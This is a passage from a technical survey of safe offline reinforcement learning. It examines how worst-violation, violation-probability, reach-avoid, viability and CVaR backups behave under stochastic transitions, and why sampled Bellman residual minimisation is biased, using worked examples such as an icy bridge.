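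The maximum and the average can conflict in a chain with only four states. Let h be −1 in the first state and −2 in the second. From the second state, the system moves with equal probability to a state with h = +2 or one with h = −3, and stays there.

| Quantity | Middle state | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worst violation W | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 |
| Outer-average value V_out | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 | max{−1, 0} = 0 |
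| Inner-average value V_in | max{−2, −0.5} = −0.5 | max{−1, −0.5} = −0.5 |

Half of all trajectories violate the constraint. Both backups still put the start in the feasible set, because their values there, 0 and −0.5, are not above zero. With FISOR's discounting at γ = 0.99, the outer-average value at the start is −0.03, so the error would remain even if a value of exactly zero counted as infeasible.

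The outer average falls below W because the backup at the middle state does not include the −1 from the start. On the harmless branch, that −1 is the worst value of the whole trajectory, but the backup uses −2 instead. The −1 enters the calculation only after the backup has averaged the two branches into one number. The inner average merges the branches one step earlier.

Remembering the worst violation so far repairs this. *To the Max* (2024), a paper on maximising the largest reward in an episode, adds an auxiliary variable that carries past rewards forward, and obtains a Bellman equation that is valid for stochastic dynamics. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does the same for costs, after using Jensen's inequality to show that the standard recursion fails. Let m be the highest h so far, including the present state. Then

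W(s, m) = E[W(s′, max{m, h(s′)})].

The maximum now acts on known quantities, and the value appears only inside an average, as it does in the expected-cost backup. In the chain, the two branches end with m = 2 and m = −1, which average to the correct 0.5. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) omits the extra variable. It defines its value as an expected maximum but computes it with the average inside the maximum, and the two are guaranteed to agree only without noise. The mistake underestimates the expected maximum, which makes a policy look worse than it is when the maximum is over rewards and a state look safer than it is when the maximum is over violations.

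However, even an exact W would not answer the question that the feasible set poses. Take the van from the icy bridge, and suppose that it stays half a metre inside its lane except on the 2 per cent of fast crossings that end one metre outside. All three quantities now equal

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−0.5) = −0.47.

The value is well below zero only because large margins on most trips offset violations on a few, and a state-wise constraint does not allow such offsetting.

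Choosing actions by these values can cause avoidable violations. Suppose that h = −1 in the present state and that there are two actions. The first always leads to a state with h = −0.1, and the second leads to h = −3 with probability 0.9 and h = +2 with probability 0.1. After that, h does not change. The first action never causes a violation and has the value −0.1 under all three definitions. The second causes a violation with probability 0.1, yet its value is −0.7 for W and V_out and −1 for V_in. A method that minimises any of these values will therefore choose the second action.

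### The exception: a signal with only two values

The standard benchmark for offline safe learning records costs but no graded violation signal, so Zheng and colleagues defined their own. In all their benchmark experiments, they set h = −1 where the cost is zero and h = 25 where it is positive. Keswani and colleagues use the same two values. The toy vehicle does have a graded signal, which is the hazard radius minus the distance to the nearest hazard.

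The maximum and the average do not conflict when h takes only two values, −1 in safe states and some H > 0 in violating states. Every value V then lies between −1 and H, so max{−1, V(s′)} = V(s′) in a safe state and max{H, V(s′)} = H in a violating state. Since the maximum is either V(s′) itself or a constant, taking it before or after averaging over s′ gives the same result. Jensen's inequality therefore holds with equality, and all three quantities coincide.

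The discounted equation is then easy to solve. In a safe state it reads

V(s) = −(1 − γ) + γE[V(s′)],

and in a violating state V(s) = H. Substitute V = −1 + (H + 1)u. The constants cancel, leaving u(s) = γE[u(s′)] in safe states and u(s) = 1 in violating ones. Each safe step multiplies u by γ until the first violation, at time T, so u(s) = E[γ^T], with γ^T counted as zero if no violation ever comes. Therefore

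V(s) = −1 + (H + 1)E[γ^T].

The value is at most zero exactly when E[γ^T] ≤ 1/(H + 1). For H = 25 the threshold is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent. If violations happen soon or not at all, E[γ^T] is close to the violation probability. FISOR's feasible set then consists of the states from which some policy keeps that probability below roughly 3.8 per cent. The fast crossing of the icy bridge has a violation probability of 2 per cent, so the state where it starts would be in the set.

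So under noise, the two-valued signal gives FISOR's output a clear meaning that differs from the definition. It is a limit on a discounted violation probability, set by the violation penalty of 25. A penalty of 9 would make the limit 10 per cent, and a penalty of 99 would make it 1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because they found that the method works best when the average fitted value is near zero, which can be monitored without running the policy. This is convenient for training, but it makes the tolerated risk depend on the composition of the dataset rather than on how much risk the application can bear. One of their objections to expected-cost methods was that somebody has to choose a cost limit, but choosing the violation penalty also amounts to choosing a limit.

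The quantity E[γ^T] is an ordinary cost value for a process that incurs a cost of 1 at the first violation and then stops. In an ablation in the FISOR paper, Zheng and colleagues used a cost value instead of the feasible value to decide which states are feasible, and reward fell on all eight simulated tasks. They attribute the feasible value's advantage to reachability analysis. But with a two-valued signal, the exact feasible value is a rescaled cost value, so the advantage must come from the threshold, the treatment of repeated violations, or how easily a network fits the rescaled targets. In their toy example, a state counts as feasible under the cost-value version only if its value is at most 0.001, a far stricter cut-off than 0.038.

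Keswani and colleagues also use the size of the fitted value. When their policy generates candidate actions, it samples more widely in states where V_h is close to −1 and more narrowly as V_h rises towards zero. In a deterministic system without discounting, the value could only be −1 or 25, but with random transitions, a 1 per cent chance of an immediate violation gives −0.74 by the formula above. Intermediate values come from noise, discounting and fitting error, and they are a sensible measure of risk to the extent that they come from noise.

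### What discounting hides

As with an expected-cost limit, discounting can hide a distant violation even without noise. If a violation is certain but T steps away, E[γ^T] equals γ^T, which at γ = 0.99 falls below 1/26 at T = 325. A state from which every policy breaks the constraint after 325 steps therefore counts as feasible. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this distance to 3,257 steps. With a graded signal that stays at −1 until a violation of size 1, the distance is only 69 steps at γ = 0.99. If h rises gradually as the danger approaches, the violation can be detected from further away.

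The discounted backup mixes h(s) with a maximum that is at least h(s), so its solution never exceeds the undiscounted one. Discounting can therefore cause missed violations but not false alarms.

Because E[γ^T] gives less weight to later violations, a policy can also lower it by delaying a violation instead of avoiding it. For example, at γ = 0.99, an action with a 3 per cent chance of immediate violation and no risk afterwards scores 0.03, while an action that leads to a certain violation 400 steps later scores 0.018. Both pass the threshold, and the method ranks the second as safer even though it always leads to a violation.

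*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the discounted equation to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. This interpretation is helpful but needs care, since a random ending is also a source of noise. On a deterministic path where h is 0, then −3, then 2 forever, the discounted equation with γ = 0.5 gives −0.5 at the second state and 0 at the start. If the episode actually ended with probability one half after each state, the expected worst violation from the start would be 0.5, because a quarter of episodes would reach the state where h = 2. The discounted value is lower for the same reason as in the three-state chain.

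### An operator that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove the blind spot. Earlier discounted forms, they argue, achieve contraction by changing what the value means. They work in continuous time and mainly with the task of reaching a target, but note that avoidance is analogous. In discrete steps and for violations, the idea is to discount the future signal itself:

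V(s) = max{h(s), γ min over a of V(s′)}.

Along a single path, the solution is the largest of h(s₀), γh(s₁), γ²h(s₂) and so on. Multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign, so the value is above zero exactly when a violation lies ahead. The violation of size 25 that is 325 steps away gives a value of about 0.95, whereas the older equation gives a value just below zero. The contraction proof is as short as before, because the next value is multiplied by γ before the maximum is taken.

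El-Hajj and colleagues tested the operator on a simple car model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The zero contour of the fitted values closely matched that of an undiscounted reference solution. However, they computed the training targets from known dynamics rather than from a dataset. They also leave open whether fitting converges, because a regression step between two backups can undo the contraction.

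The operator has a drawback similar to the one Zheng and colleagues criticize in cost values. Over an infinite horizon, γ^t h(s_t) tends to zero, so its supremum over time is never negative. Every safe state therefore has a value of exactly 0, and a small positive fitting error is enough to make it look unsafe. Values can be negative only with a finite horizon. With 100 steps to go at γ = 0.99, a state whose path stays at h = −1 has a value of −0.37.

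Does the operator cover random transitions? The proofs do not. They assume that the present state and the control determine the path, and El-Hajj and colleagues leave stochastic dynamics to future work. But it is possible to see what would happen if one put an average around the maximum:

V(s) = E[max{h(s), γV(s′)}].

Starting from V = 0, every round gives values of at least zero, so the solution is never negative. If no violation is possible, V = 0 solves the equation. If one is possible, V(s) is at least γE[V(s′)] at every step, and hence at least the average of γ^T h(s_T) over the trajectories that violate, which is positive. Over an unlimited horizon, the sign of V is therefore still correct under noise when the requirement is no violation with probability one. In the three-state chain at γ = 0.99, the start state gets 0.98 and is correctly classified as infeasible. The older backups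 failed because good outcomes could contribute large negative numbers to the average, which cannot happen here because the values are never negative.

This repair fails with a finite horizon, because values can again be negative. If the chain ends after its third state, the start gets −0.01 and is wrongly classed as feasible. With an unlimited horizon, the difficulty lies in estimating the value rather than in the equation. The 2 per cent risk of sliding one metre out of the lane gives the approach to the bridge a value of about 0.02, which a fitted function would have to distinguish reliably from 0. In practice, somebody would again set a small positive threshold, as with a cost value.

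### Averaging inside the maximum: Rao and colleagues

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, include random transitions explicitly. Their work concerns learning by interaction, with an adversary that chooses a disturbance after seeing the agent's action. Converted to violations, their safety value for a given policy is

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), E[V_h(s′)]},

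where the adversary's choice is understood. This is the discounted inner-average value, the lowest of the possible definitions.

A second equation combines safety with reward. With Q for the joint value and r for the reward, it reads

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, −h(s)} + γ min{r + E[V(s′)], −Q_h(s, a)}.

The safety margin −Q_h caps an action's joint value, so any predicted future reward above the margin does not increase that value. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a stopping problem, in which an inspector stops the collection of reward once the predicted return reaches the margin and substitutes the safety value. Because the cap compares metres of clearance with units of reward, they rescale the safety signal to match the reward.

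Rao and colleagues prove that the safety backup is a contraction for a fixed policy, and that the joint backup is a contraction for a fixed safety value. Both proofs remain valid with random transitions. The coupled system is harder to analyze because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the policy and make the safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly, and prove that this scheme converges.

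But a contraction proof only shows that the equation has one solution, not that the solution has the intended meaning. As γ approaches 1, Rao and colleagues interpret the states with a non-positive safety value, in the sign convention used here, as those from which the policy keeps the agent safe. In the three-state chain, the start state has a value of −0.5 and would be classified as safe, although half of all trajectories violate the constraint. If an adversary chooses between the two branches, the value is +2 and the state is correctly classified as unsafe. The safety claim can therefore hold only where the adversarial disturbance, rather than chance, determines every transition that could lead to harm. Rao and colleagues found almost no violations in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, which is consistent with the operator handling that case correctly.

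Learning the inner average from a dataset adds another difficulty, because the convergence proof assumes unbiased estimates of the backup. When the average belongs inside the maximum, a maximum computed from one recorded next state is a biased estimate.

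## Proofs about backups for violation probability and tail risk

Worst-violation backups go wrong under noise because they average safety margins, so large margins on most trajectories can offset violations on a few. A method can avoid this by defining safety in terms of probability before it sets up a recursion. It can estimate the probability of a violation, bound the probability of reaching the goal safely from below, require safety with probability one, or average over only the worst trajectories.

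### RESPO: the probability of ever breaking the constraint

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce RESPO, which learns the violation probability φ(s) of a policy. They prove that

φ(s) = max{1(h(s) > 0), E[φ(s′)]},

where the average covers both the policy's choice of action and the next state.

The proof has to move an average inside the maximum. This step is valid here because the indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, which is the two-valued exception from the previous section, but it is not valid for a graded signal. If s already violates the constraint, both sides equal 1. Otherwise, both equal the average of φ(s′). In the chain that ends at h = +2 or h = −3 with equal probability, φ at the start is 0.5, which is the correct violation probability.

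Ganai and colleagues write that the value function of Yu and colleagues does not directly apply to random transitions. Their main reason is that a state and a policy no longer determine a single trajectory, so membership in the feasible set becomes a matter of probability. In much of the state space, even the best policy may reach a violation with small probability. A yes-or-no definition of feasibility would exclude all of those states, which they consider impractical. They also object that the worst violation is a weak training signal, since it doesn't change when a policy removes smaller violations. In an ablation that kept φ but used the worst violation as the safety critic, cumulative costs were very high.

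RESPO therefore uses φ only to weigh reward against safety, and measures safety itself with an ordinary cost value V_c. With V_r for the reward value, it maximises the average over starting states of

V_r(s)(1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s)φ*(s),

subject to V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s). Here φ* is the violation probability of the policy with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve. Suppose that one action leaves the lane by a metre with probability 0.3, while another always leaves it by ten centimetres. The action that always leaves the lane has the lower expected cost, 0.1 against 0.3, so φ* is 1 even though a policy with a violation probability of 0.3 exists.

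The exact recursion is also unsuitable for training, because φ = 1 in every state satisfies it. In practice, RESPO fits φ to max{1(h(s) > 0), γφ(s′)}, and the solution is again E[γ^T], where T is the time of the first violation. Discounting gives distant violations less weight here too, so the trained function is biased towards classifying dangerous states as safe.

Ganai and colleagues prove that RESPO converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy in finite decision processes. The proof requires four learning rates of different orders, with the critics fastest, then the policy, then φ, and the constraint multiplier slowest. It also assumes fresh trajectories from the current policy, which an offline learner does not have. They separately prove that the optimal policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, but only for deterministic systems. Under random transitions,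 therefore, only the recursion for φ under a given policy carries over to a fixed dataset.

### Reach-avoid certificates: a lower bound on success

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which the agent must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The probability of success must be at least p, and among the policies that achieve this, the agent should find the cheapest. They set h = M in unsafe states and h = −M elsewhere, for some constant M > 0. A second signal g equals −M in the target and is positive elsewhere. For a fixed policy, their operator is

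V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γE[V(s′)]}}.

This backup is a contraction under any transition probabilities, by the same argument as for the earlier discounted backups. The solution equals −M in the target and M in unsafe states. Everywhere else, γE[V(s′)] is at least −γM, so the outer maximum has no effect and V(s) = min{g(s), γE[V(s′)]}.

The main theorem is that, wherever V(s) is negative, the probability of success is at least −V(s)/M. Pan and colleagues call a function with this property a reach-avoid probability certificate. They prove the theorem by checking −V/M against conditions that one of them, Bai Xue, had established earlier. A direct argument is short and gives slightly more. Let S(s) be the average of γ^T over trajectories, where T is the number of steps to the target and failed trajectories count as zero. Then S is 1 in the target, 0 in unsafe states and γE[S(s′)] elsewhere.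 Write U = −V/M, so that outside the target and the unsafe set

U(s) = max{−g(s)/M, γE[U(s′)]}.

Suppose that U exceeded S somewhere, by at most D > 0. In the target and in unsafe states there is no excess. Elsewhere, −g/M is negative and so lies below S, while γE[U(s′)] exceeds γE[S(s′)] by at most γD. The excess would then be at most γD everywhere, which contradicts the choice of D as the smallest such bound. Therefore

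−V(s)/M ≤ S(s) ≤ probability of success.

Discounting causes the gap between S and the probability of success. If success is certain but takes 100 steps, S is 0.37 at γ = 0.99. With p = 0.5, the threshold that Pan and colleagues use in their experiments, the certificate cannot approve any plan that needs more than 68 steps, however reliable it is. This error makes the certificate too cautious. Discounting also lowers the estimate in RESPO, but that estimate measures harm, so the same factor γ^T makes RESPO understate the risk.

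The other gap, between −V/M and S, comes from the value M in unsafe states. When the outcome is one step away and the success probability is q, the certificate is γ(2q − 1) when this is positive, because each failure cancels a success instead of counting as zero. The certificate falls to zero at q = 0.5, where it gives no information.

To undo the discounting, Pan and colleagues divide −V/M by a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over successful trajectories only. They describe the result as an optimisation surrogate, not a certified bound. But S(s) equals this factor multiplied by the probability of success, so the inequality above shows that the quotient is still a lower bound on that probability if V and the factor are both exact and belong to the same policy. Estimation removes this guarantee, because a network fits the factor to successful runs of a policy that keeps changing. If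 the network outputs 0.30 where the true factor is 0.37, the estimated success probability is almost a quarter too high, and a policy that misses the threshold can appear to meet it.

The inequality also means that Pan and colleagues' operator never gives a better certificate than S, which has a simpler recursion. They reject that recursion because its training signal is sparse. It does not distinguish between states outside the target until some trajectory reaches the target. With equal training budgets and the compensation factor in both versions, the simpler recursion reached the target in 32 per cent of runs on a simulated hopping robot with noisy actions, and the new operator in 94 per cent. The positive values of g guide the learner in states where the certificate is not yet informative, but they also loosen the bound.

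In training, Pan and colleagues compute the maximum and minimum from one sampled next state and then average, whereas the theorem averages first. This reversal materially changed the result for the feasible value, but here the bound still holds because the argument about the excess D applies to each possible next state separately. By Jensen's inequality, the reversed order also gives a lower V and so a tighter certificate. Pan and colleagues learn by interaction, but a fixed dataset with one next state per tuple needs the bound to hold with this order.

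Counting steps is another way to avoid discounting. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, start from the exact probability of success within k steps. This probability is 1 in the target and 0 in unsafe states. Elsewhere, it is 0 when no steps remain, and otherwise it is the average, over possible next states, of the probability of success within k − 1 steps. A function that only approximately satisfies these relations still gives a lower bound once the errors are subtracted. The errors add up, so an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps lowers the certified probability by 0.1. However, the method needs a known model of the dynamics and the noise to compute the averages, and a separate function for each number of remaining steps.

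### MoViL: safety with probability one

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), the method of Wang and Zhang, fits no probability over the whole future. It repeatedly removes states from a set. K₀ contains all states that do not violate the constraint. Each round keeps the states from which some action leads back into the current set with certainty:

K_{k+1} = {s in K_k : P(K_k | s, a) = 1 for some action a}.

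K_k therefore contains the states from which some policy stays safe for k more steps with probability one. The condition allows random transitions because it covers every next state with positive probability. There is no discounting, so a violation 1,000 steps ahead removes a state as reliably as one two steps ahead, but only after 1,000 rounds.

Theorem 1 states that these sets shrink to exactly the states from which some policy can stay safe forever with probability one. It assumes that K₀ is closed, that the action set is closed and bounded, and that transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. Such conditions are necessary. Suppose a state offers infinitely many actions, and action n keeps the system safe for n steps before a violation. The state then belongs to every K_k, because some action is safe for k steps, yet no action is safe forever. Under the theorem's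 assumptions, the actions that are safe for k steps form closed, bounded, nested sets, so at least one action belongs to all of them. That action keeps the system in the limiting set with probability one.

The drawback of requiring safety with probability one is that a tiny risk counts the same as a large one. If Gaussian noise can carry the system from every state into a violation, however improbably, K₁ is empty. No dataset can confirm a probability of one either, since a rare failure may not have occurred in the logged crossings.

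Theorem 2 covers learning from data and assumes deterministic transitions. The algorithm labels a recorded transition positive if it is free of violations and ends in the previous set, and it keeps a state if the estimated share of positive labels there is at least p_min. Suppose that, from every state of some set C, the behaviour policy stays safely in C with probability at least b, and that the estimated shares are too high by at most e₊ and too low by at most e₋. If e₊ < p_min ≤ b − e₋, then every fitted set contains C and lies inside K_k, the set kept by the exact recursion.

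The proof needs determinism to exclude bad states. With deterministic transitions, if no action leads from s into the previous set, every label at s is zero, and any positive threshold above the estimation error removes s. With random transitions, a state outside K_k can still have many positive labels. If the fast crossing is the only way over the icy bridge, 98 per cent of the labels at the approach are positive, far above the p_min of 0.1 that Wang and Zhang use, so the approach stays in the fitted set. Errors can also compound over several stages. If a route has ten stages and only a tenth of the transitions at each stage are safe, every stage passes the threshold, although the chance of completing the route safely is one in ten billion. The proof does not need determinism to show that the fitted set contains C.

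MoViL also keeps a recorded state in the set if the trajectory continued safely from that state for k steps. In a deterministic system, one such run proves that the state belongs to K_k. When transitions are random, as in driving on ice, the run may have been safe only by luck, but MoViL still keeps the state in the set.

Wang and Zhang point out that when transitions are random, their action score estimates the probability that an action avoids a violation and leads into the fitted set. They also repeat that Theorem 2 assumes determinism. In benchmark tests, an action needs a score of at least 0.99. With exact probabilities, this threshold rules out the fast crossing, whose score is 0.98. But the threshold applies to each step separately, so a policy that takes 100 steps with a score of exactly 0.99 each finishes safely only 37 per cent of the time if every failure is a violation.

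### Conditional value at risk

The violation probability, the certificates and the viable sets ignore how severe a violation is. RESPO's cost value includes severity, but averages it over all trips. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst outcomes only. For a random cost X and a risk level α between 0 and 1, it is the average of X over the worst share α of cases, or

CVaR_α(X) = min over z of {z + E[max(X − z, 0)]/α}.

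CVaR_α is the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. If X is the worst violation on a trip and CVaR_α(X) ≤ 0, the violation probability is below α. Otherwise, the worst fraction α of trips would all have X > 0, and their average would be positive. Requiring only that the expected worst violation be at most 0 does not guarantee this bound.

Static CVaR applies this formula once, to the total cost over a whole trajectory. It has no recursion on the state alone, as two examples with α = 0.5 show. In both, a trajectory enters branch A or branch B with equal probability, and B costs nothing. Branch A always costs 10 in the first example, and costs 0 or 10 with equal probability in the second. In both examples, branch A has a CVaR of 10 and branch B has a CVaR of 0. But the worst half of all trajectories costs 10 on average in the first example and 5 in the second,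 so no formula that uses only the CVaR of each branch at level 0.5 can give both answers.

An iterated version, which applies CVaR again at every step, does have a recursion on the state, but it measures something different. With α = 0.1, after two steps it may cover only the worst tenth of the worst tenth, or 1 per cent of trips.

To evaluate static CVaR exactly, it is enough to add the current risk level to the state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give a simple proof of this decomposition, which goes back to work by Pflug and Pichler. Converted to costs, it reads

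CVaR_α(X) = max over w of Σ P(s′) w(s′) CVaR_{αw(s′)}(X | s′),

where the weights w(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average to 1. The weights shift attention towards bad branches, and the risk level in each branch changes with them. In the example where A costs 0 or 10, the maximum gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0. The risk level in A becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, so A contributes its plain mean, and the result is 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5, as required.

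In 2015, Yinlam Chow and co-authors turned this formula into an optimisation method by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level, and many later papers adopted it. Hau and colleagues prove that the method can fail no matter how finely the range of risk levels is divided. Their counterexample has a single decision, and is given here with the signs reversed and 100 added to make every cost non-negative. A trip starts in state A or B with equal probability. In A, a gamble costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, while a fixed option costs 100. In B, the only action costs 90. With α = 0.5, the fixed option gives a CVaR of 100, because the worst half of trips are those through A. The gamble gives (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. The lowest achievable value is therefore 100, but the recursion returns 96.

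The error comes from exchanging the order of a minimum and a maximum. The true problem fixes the policy before finding the weights that make it look worst, whereas the recursion fixes the weights first and lets the action depend on them. A real policy cannot change its action according to which trips later turn out to form the worst half. If all the weight falls on A, the risk level there is 1 and the gamble scores better, with a mean of 60, so the recursion omits the case in which the fixed option costs 100 on every trip in the tail. The most harmful remaining weights put A at level 0.6, where both options score 100, and the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96.

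Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, identify when this happens. For deterministic policies that depend on the state and the risk level, they prove that the recursion never overstates the CVaR of costs. It is exact if and only if risk levels can be assigned along all trajectories so that they fit both the true worst trips and the policy's actions. No such assignment exists in the example, because if the policy takes the fixed option at level 0.6, the true tail puts A at level 1, where the policy would have gambled. Understating the cost is dangerous for a safety constraint, since a limit of 98 would appear achievable although no policy meets it. The decomposition remains valid for checking an ordinary policy, which ignores the risk level.

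Godbout and Durand also show that a better algorithm on the same enlarged state cannot fully fix the method. In a version of the counterexample with three actions, the best policies for initial risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current risk level of 0.5. Each needs a different action there, so no single policy that chooses actions from the state and risk level can be optimal for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

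Storing the cost so far does work for optimisation, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect it. For a fixed z, the learner minimises the expectation of max(X − z, 0). This quantity depends only on the final total, so an ordinary backup on the state and the running total is valid. An outer search then finds the best z. The method takes a lot of computation because the running total is continuous and may have no upper limit. But it suits fixed datasets fairly well, because the learner can attach any running total to a recorded tuple and compute the next one from the recorded cost, much as BCRL does with budgets.

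The results differ for related risk measures. Value at risk is roughly the cost that a trip exceeds with probability at most α, and Hau and colleagues prove that it can be decomposed both to evaluate a policy and to optimise one. When outcomes are costs, choosing the policy and dividing the risk between branches are both minimisations, so their order does not matter. Entropic value at risk uses a measure of information to limit how far outcomes can be reweighted, and they show that a published decomposition of it fails even for a fixed policy.

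### Distributional critics on fixed datasets

A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of the future total instead of its mean. For a given policy, this works with random transitions because the distribution at one state is a mixture of the distributions at the next states, each scaled by γ and shifted by the immediate cost. One can then compute CVaR at the start from the fitted distribution.

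Offline methods of this kind have mainly addressed the risk of a low return. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced CODAC. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) uses CODAC and a similar method, ORAAC, as baselines on fixed datasets. It optimises static CVaR among other measures and reports normalised returns, with no separate limit on cost. A low return can result from a slow trip or, if the reward penalises accidents, from an accident. Offline safe learning would need the distribution of the cost or of the worst violation, separate from the reward.

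Choosing the action with the lowest CVaR_α in each state can be wrong even when the distribution of costs is known exactly. In state A of the counterexample, the gamble has a CVaR of 120 at level 0.5 and the fixed option has a CVaR of 100, so an agent following this rule takes the fixed option. That is right when B costs 90, but if B costs nothing, the gamble lowers the CVaR of the whole trip from 100 to 60. As with the two towns under an expected-cost limit, the right action in A depends on the cost in B, even though a trip that reaches A never reaches B.

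### The icy bridge under each definition

Suppose the fast crossing is the only way over the icy bridge. With probability 0.98, the van stays half a metre inside its lane and reaches the far side, which is the target. With probability 0.02, it slides one metre outside the lane. The table below uses γ = 0.99 and exact values. It also includes two variations. In one, 99 steps of safe driving precede the crossing. In the other, the slide ends ten metres outside the lane.

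| Quantity at the start | Crossing at once | Crossing after 99 steps | Ten-metre slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability φ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| φ with RESPO's discounting | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Certified success −V/M | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Certified success after compensation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Exact viable set | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| CVaR of the worst violation, α = 0.1 | −0.2 m | −0.2 m | 1.6 m |

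If the application tolerates a violation probability of 3 per cent, the exact φ correctly accepts the crossing in every column. The certificate must reach 0.97 to accept the crossing, and it falls short even after compensation because each failure counts against it twice. RESPO's discounted value also accepts the crossing, but it would accept one with a true risk of 8 per cent if 99 steps of safe driving came first.

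CVaR is the only quantity in the table that distinguishes a one-metre slide from a ten-metre slide, but its value also depends strongly on the risk level. At α = 0.05, the one-metre slide has a CVaR of 0.1, so a limit of zero rules out a crossing that it allows at α = 0.1. The sign changes at α = 0.06, three times the actual violation probability, because the tail also includes safe trips, whose half-metre margin partly offsets the slide.

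## Sampling analysis: which regressions recover the intended backup

The proofs so far assume exact backups, which average over every possible next state. A dataset contains only one next state for each recorded visit, so an offline learner has to recover the average by regression. Whether it succeeds depends on the loss it minimises, and more data does not help if the loss is wrong. Suppose that the dataset contains unlimited visits to every state and recorded action, each with one next state, and that the function class can represent any function. We can then work out what the regression converges to under each loss.

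### The variance hidden in a squared residual

An obvious way to solve a Bellman equation is to make its two sides as nearly equal as possible. The difference between them is the Bellman residual, and Bellman residual minimisation looks for the function with the smallest average squared residual. For a candidate cost value Q, let V(s′) be the average or minimum of Q(s′, a′) over actions. The residual contains E[V(s′)], which the learner does not know, so it is tempting to insert the recorded next state instead:

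u = c + γV(s′) − Q(s, a).

This sampled residual has the right mean, but its square does not. Write V(s′) as E[V(s′)] + D, where the deviation D has mean zero. When we square u and average over next states, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

E[u²] = (c + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s, a))² + γ² Var(V(s′)).

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this decomposition for a general value function. The variance term would be harmless if it were constant, but it depends on the function the learner is fitting. The learner can therefore lower its loss by making the values of the possible next states more alike, even if they differ in safety.

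Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example that converts easily to costs. State A leads to B or C with equal probability and costs nothing. B then costs 1, C costs 0, and the episode ends. With γ = 1, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The average squared sampled residual is

½[(V_B − V_A)² + (V_C − V_A)² + (1 − V_B)² + V_C²].

At the minimum, V_B lies halfway between V_A and 1, V_C lies halfway between V_A and 0, and V_A lies halfway between V_B and V_C, so the values are 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Their loss is 0.125, while the true values have a loss of 0.25. A safety rule that excludes states with a cost value above 0.8 would not exclude B, which is certain to cost 1. Checking the start state, A, would not reveal the error, because its value is correct.

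The error is larger when the hazard is rare. If A leads to B with probability p, the same calculation gives V_A = p and V_B = (1 + p)/2. For the icy bridge, where 2 per cent of fast crossings end in a slide, the sliding state gets a value of 0.51 instead of 1.

An unbiased estimate of the squared residual needs two independent next states from the same state and action. The product of the two sampled residuals then has the right average because their deviations are independent. Zhu and Ying (2019), in *Borrowing From the Future*, call this the double sampling problem. A simulator can return to the same state and draw again, but *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that nobody can construct such pairs from logged data. Zhu and Ying's method takes the randomness for the second sample from later steps of the same trajectory. They show that it stays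 close to the unbiased method if transition probabilities change slowly from state to state, a condition that fails at the edge of an ice patch, where they change abruptly.

The problem also affects how trained networks are evaluated. Comparing two cost functions by their squared sampled residuals on held-out data favours the one that values B at 0.75 over the correct one. Residual minimisation is also used in offline safe learning. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) write in *V-OCBF* that COptiDICE, an earlier method for expected-cost limits, inherits the difficulties of residual minimisation.

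### Frozen targets and other repairs

Fitted Q iteration avoids the bias because it holds the previous round's function fixed in the target. The decomposition still applies, but the variance is now that of the old V(s′), which does not depend on Q, so the minimiser is the exact backup. In the three-state example, starting from zero, the first round sets B to 1 and C to 0, the second sets A to 0.5, and later rounds change nothing.

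Neural-network methods freeze the target with a target network, a copy of the value network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) calls the resulting update a semi-gradient step because the gradient ignores the target's dependence on the parameters. Standard temporal-difference learning is the special case that refreshes the copy after every update. The one line of code that stops the gradient from passing through the target can therefore determine whether B ends up at 1 or 0.75.

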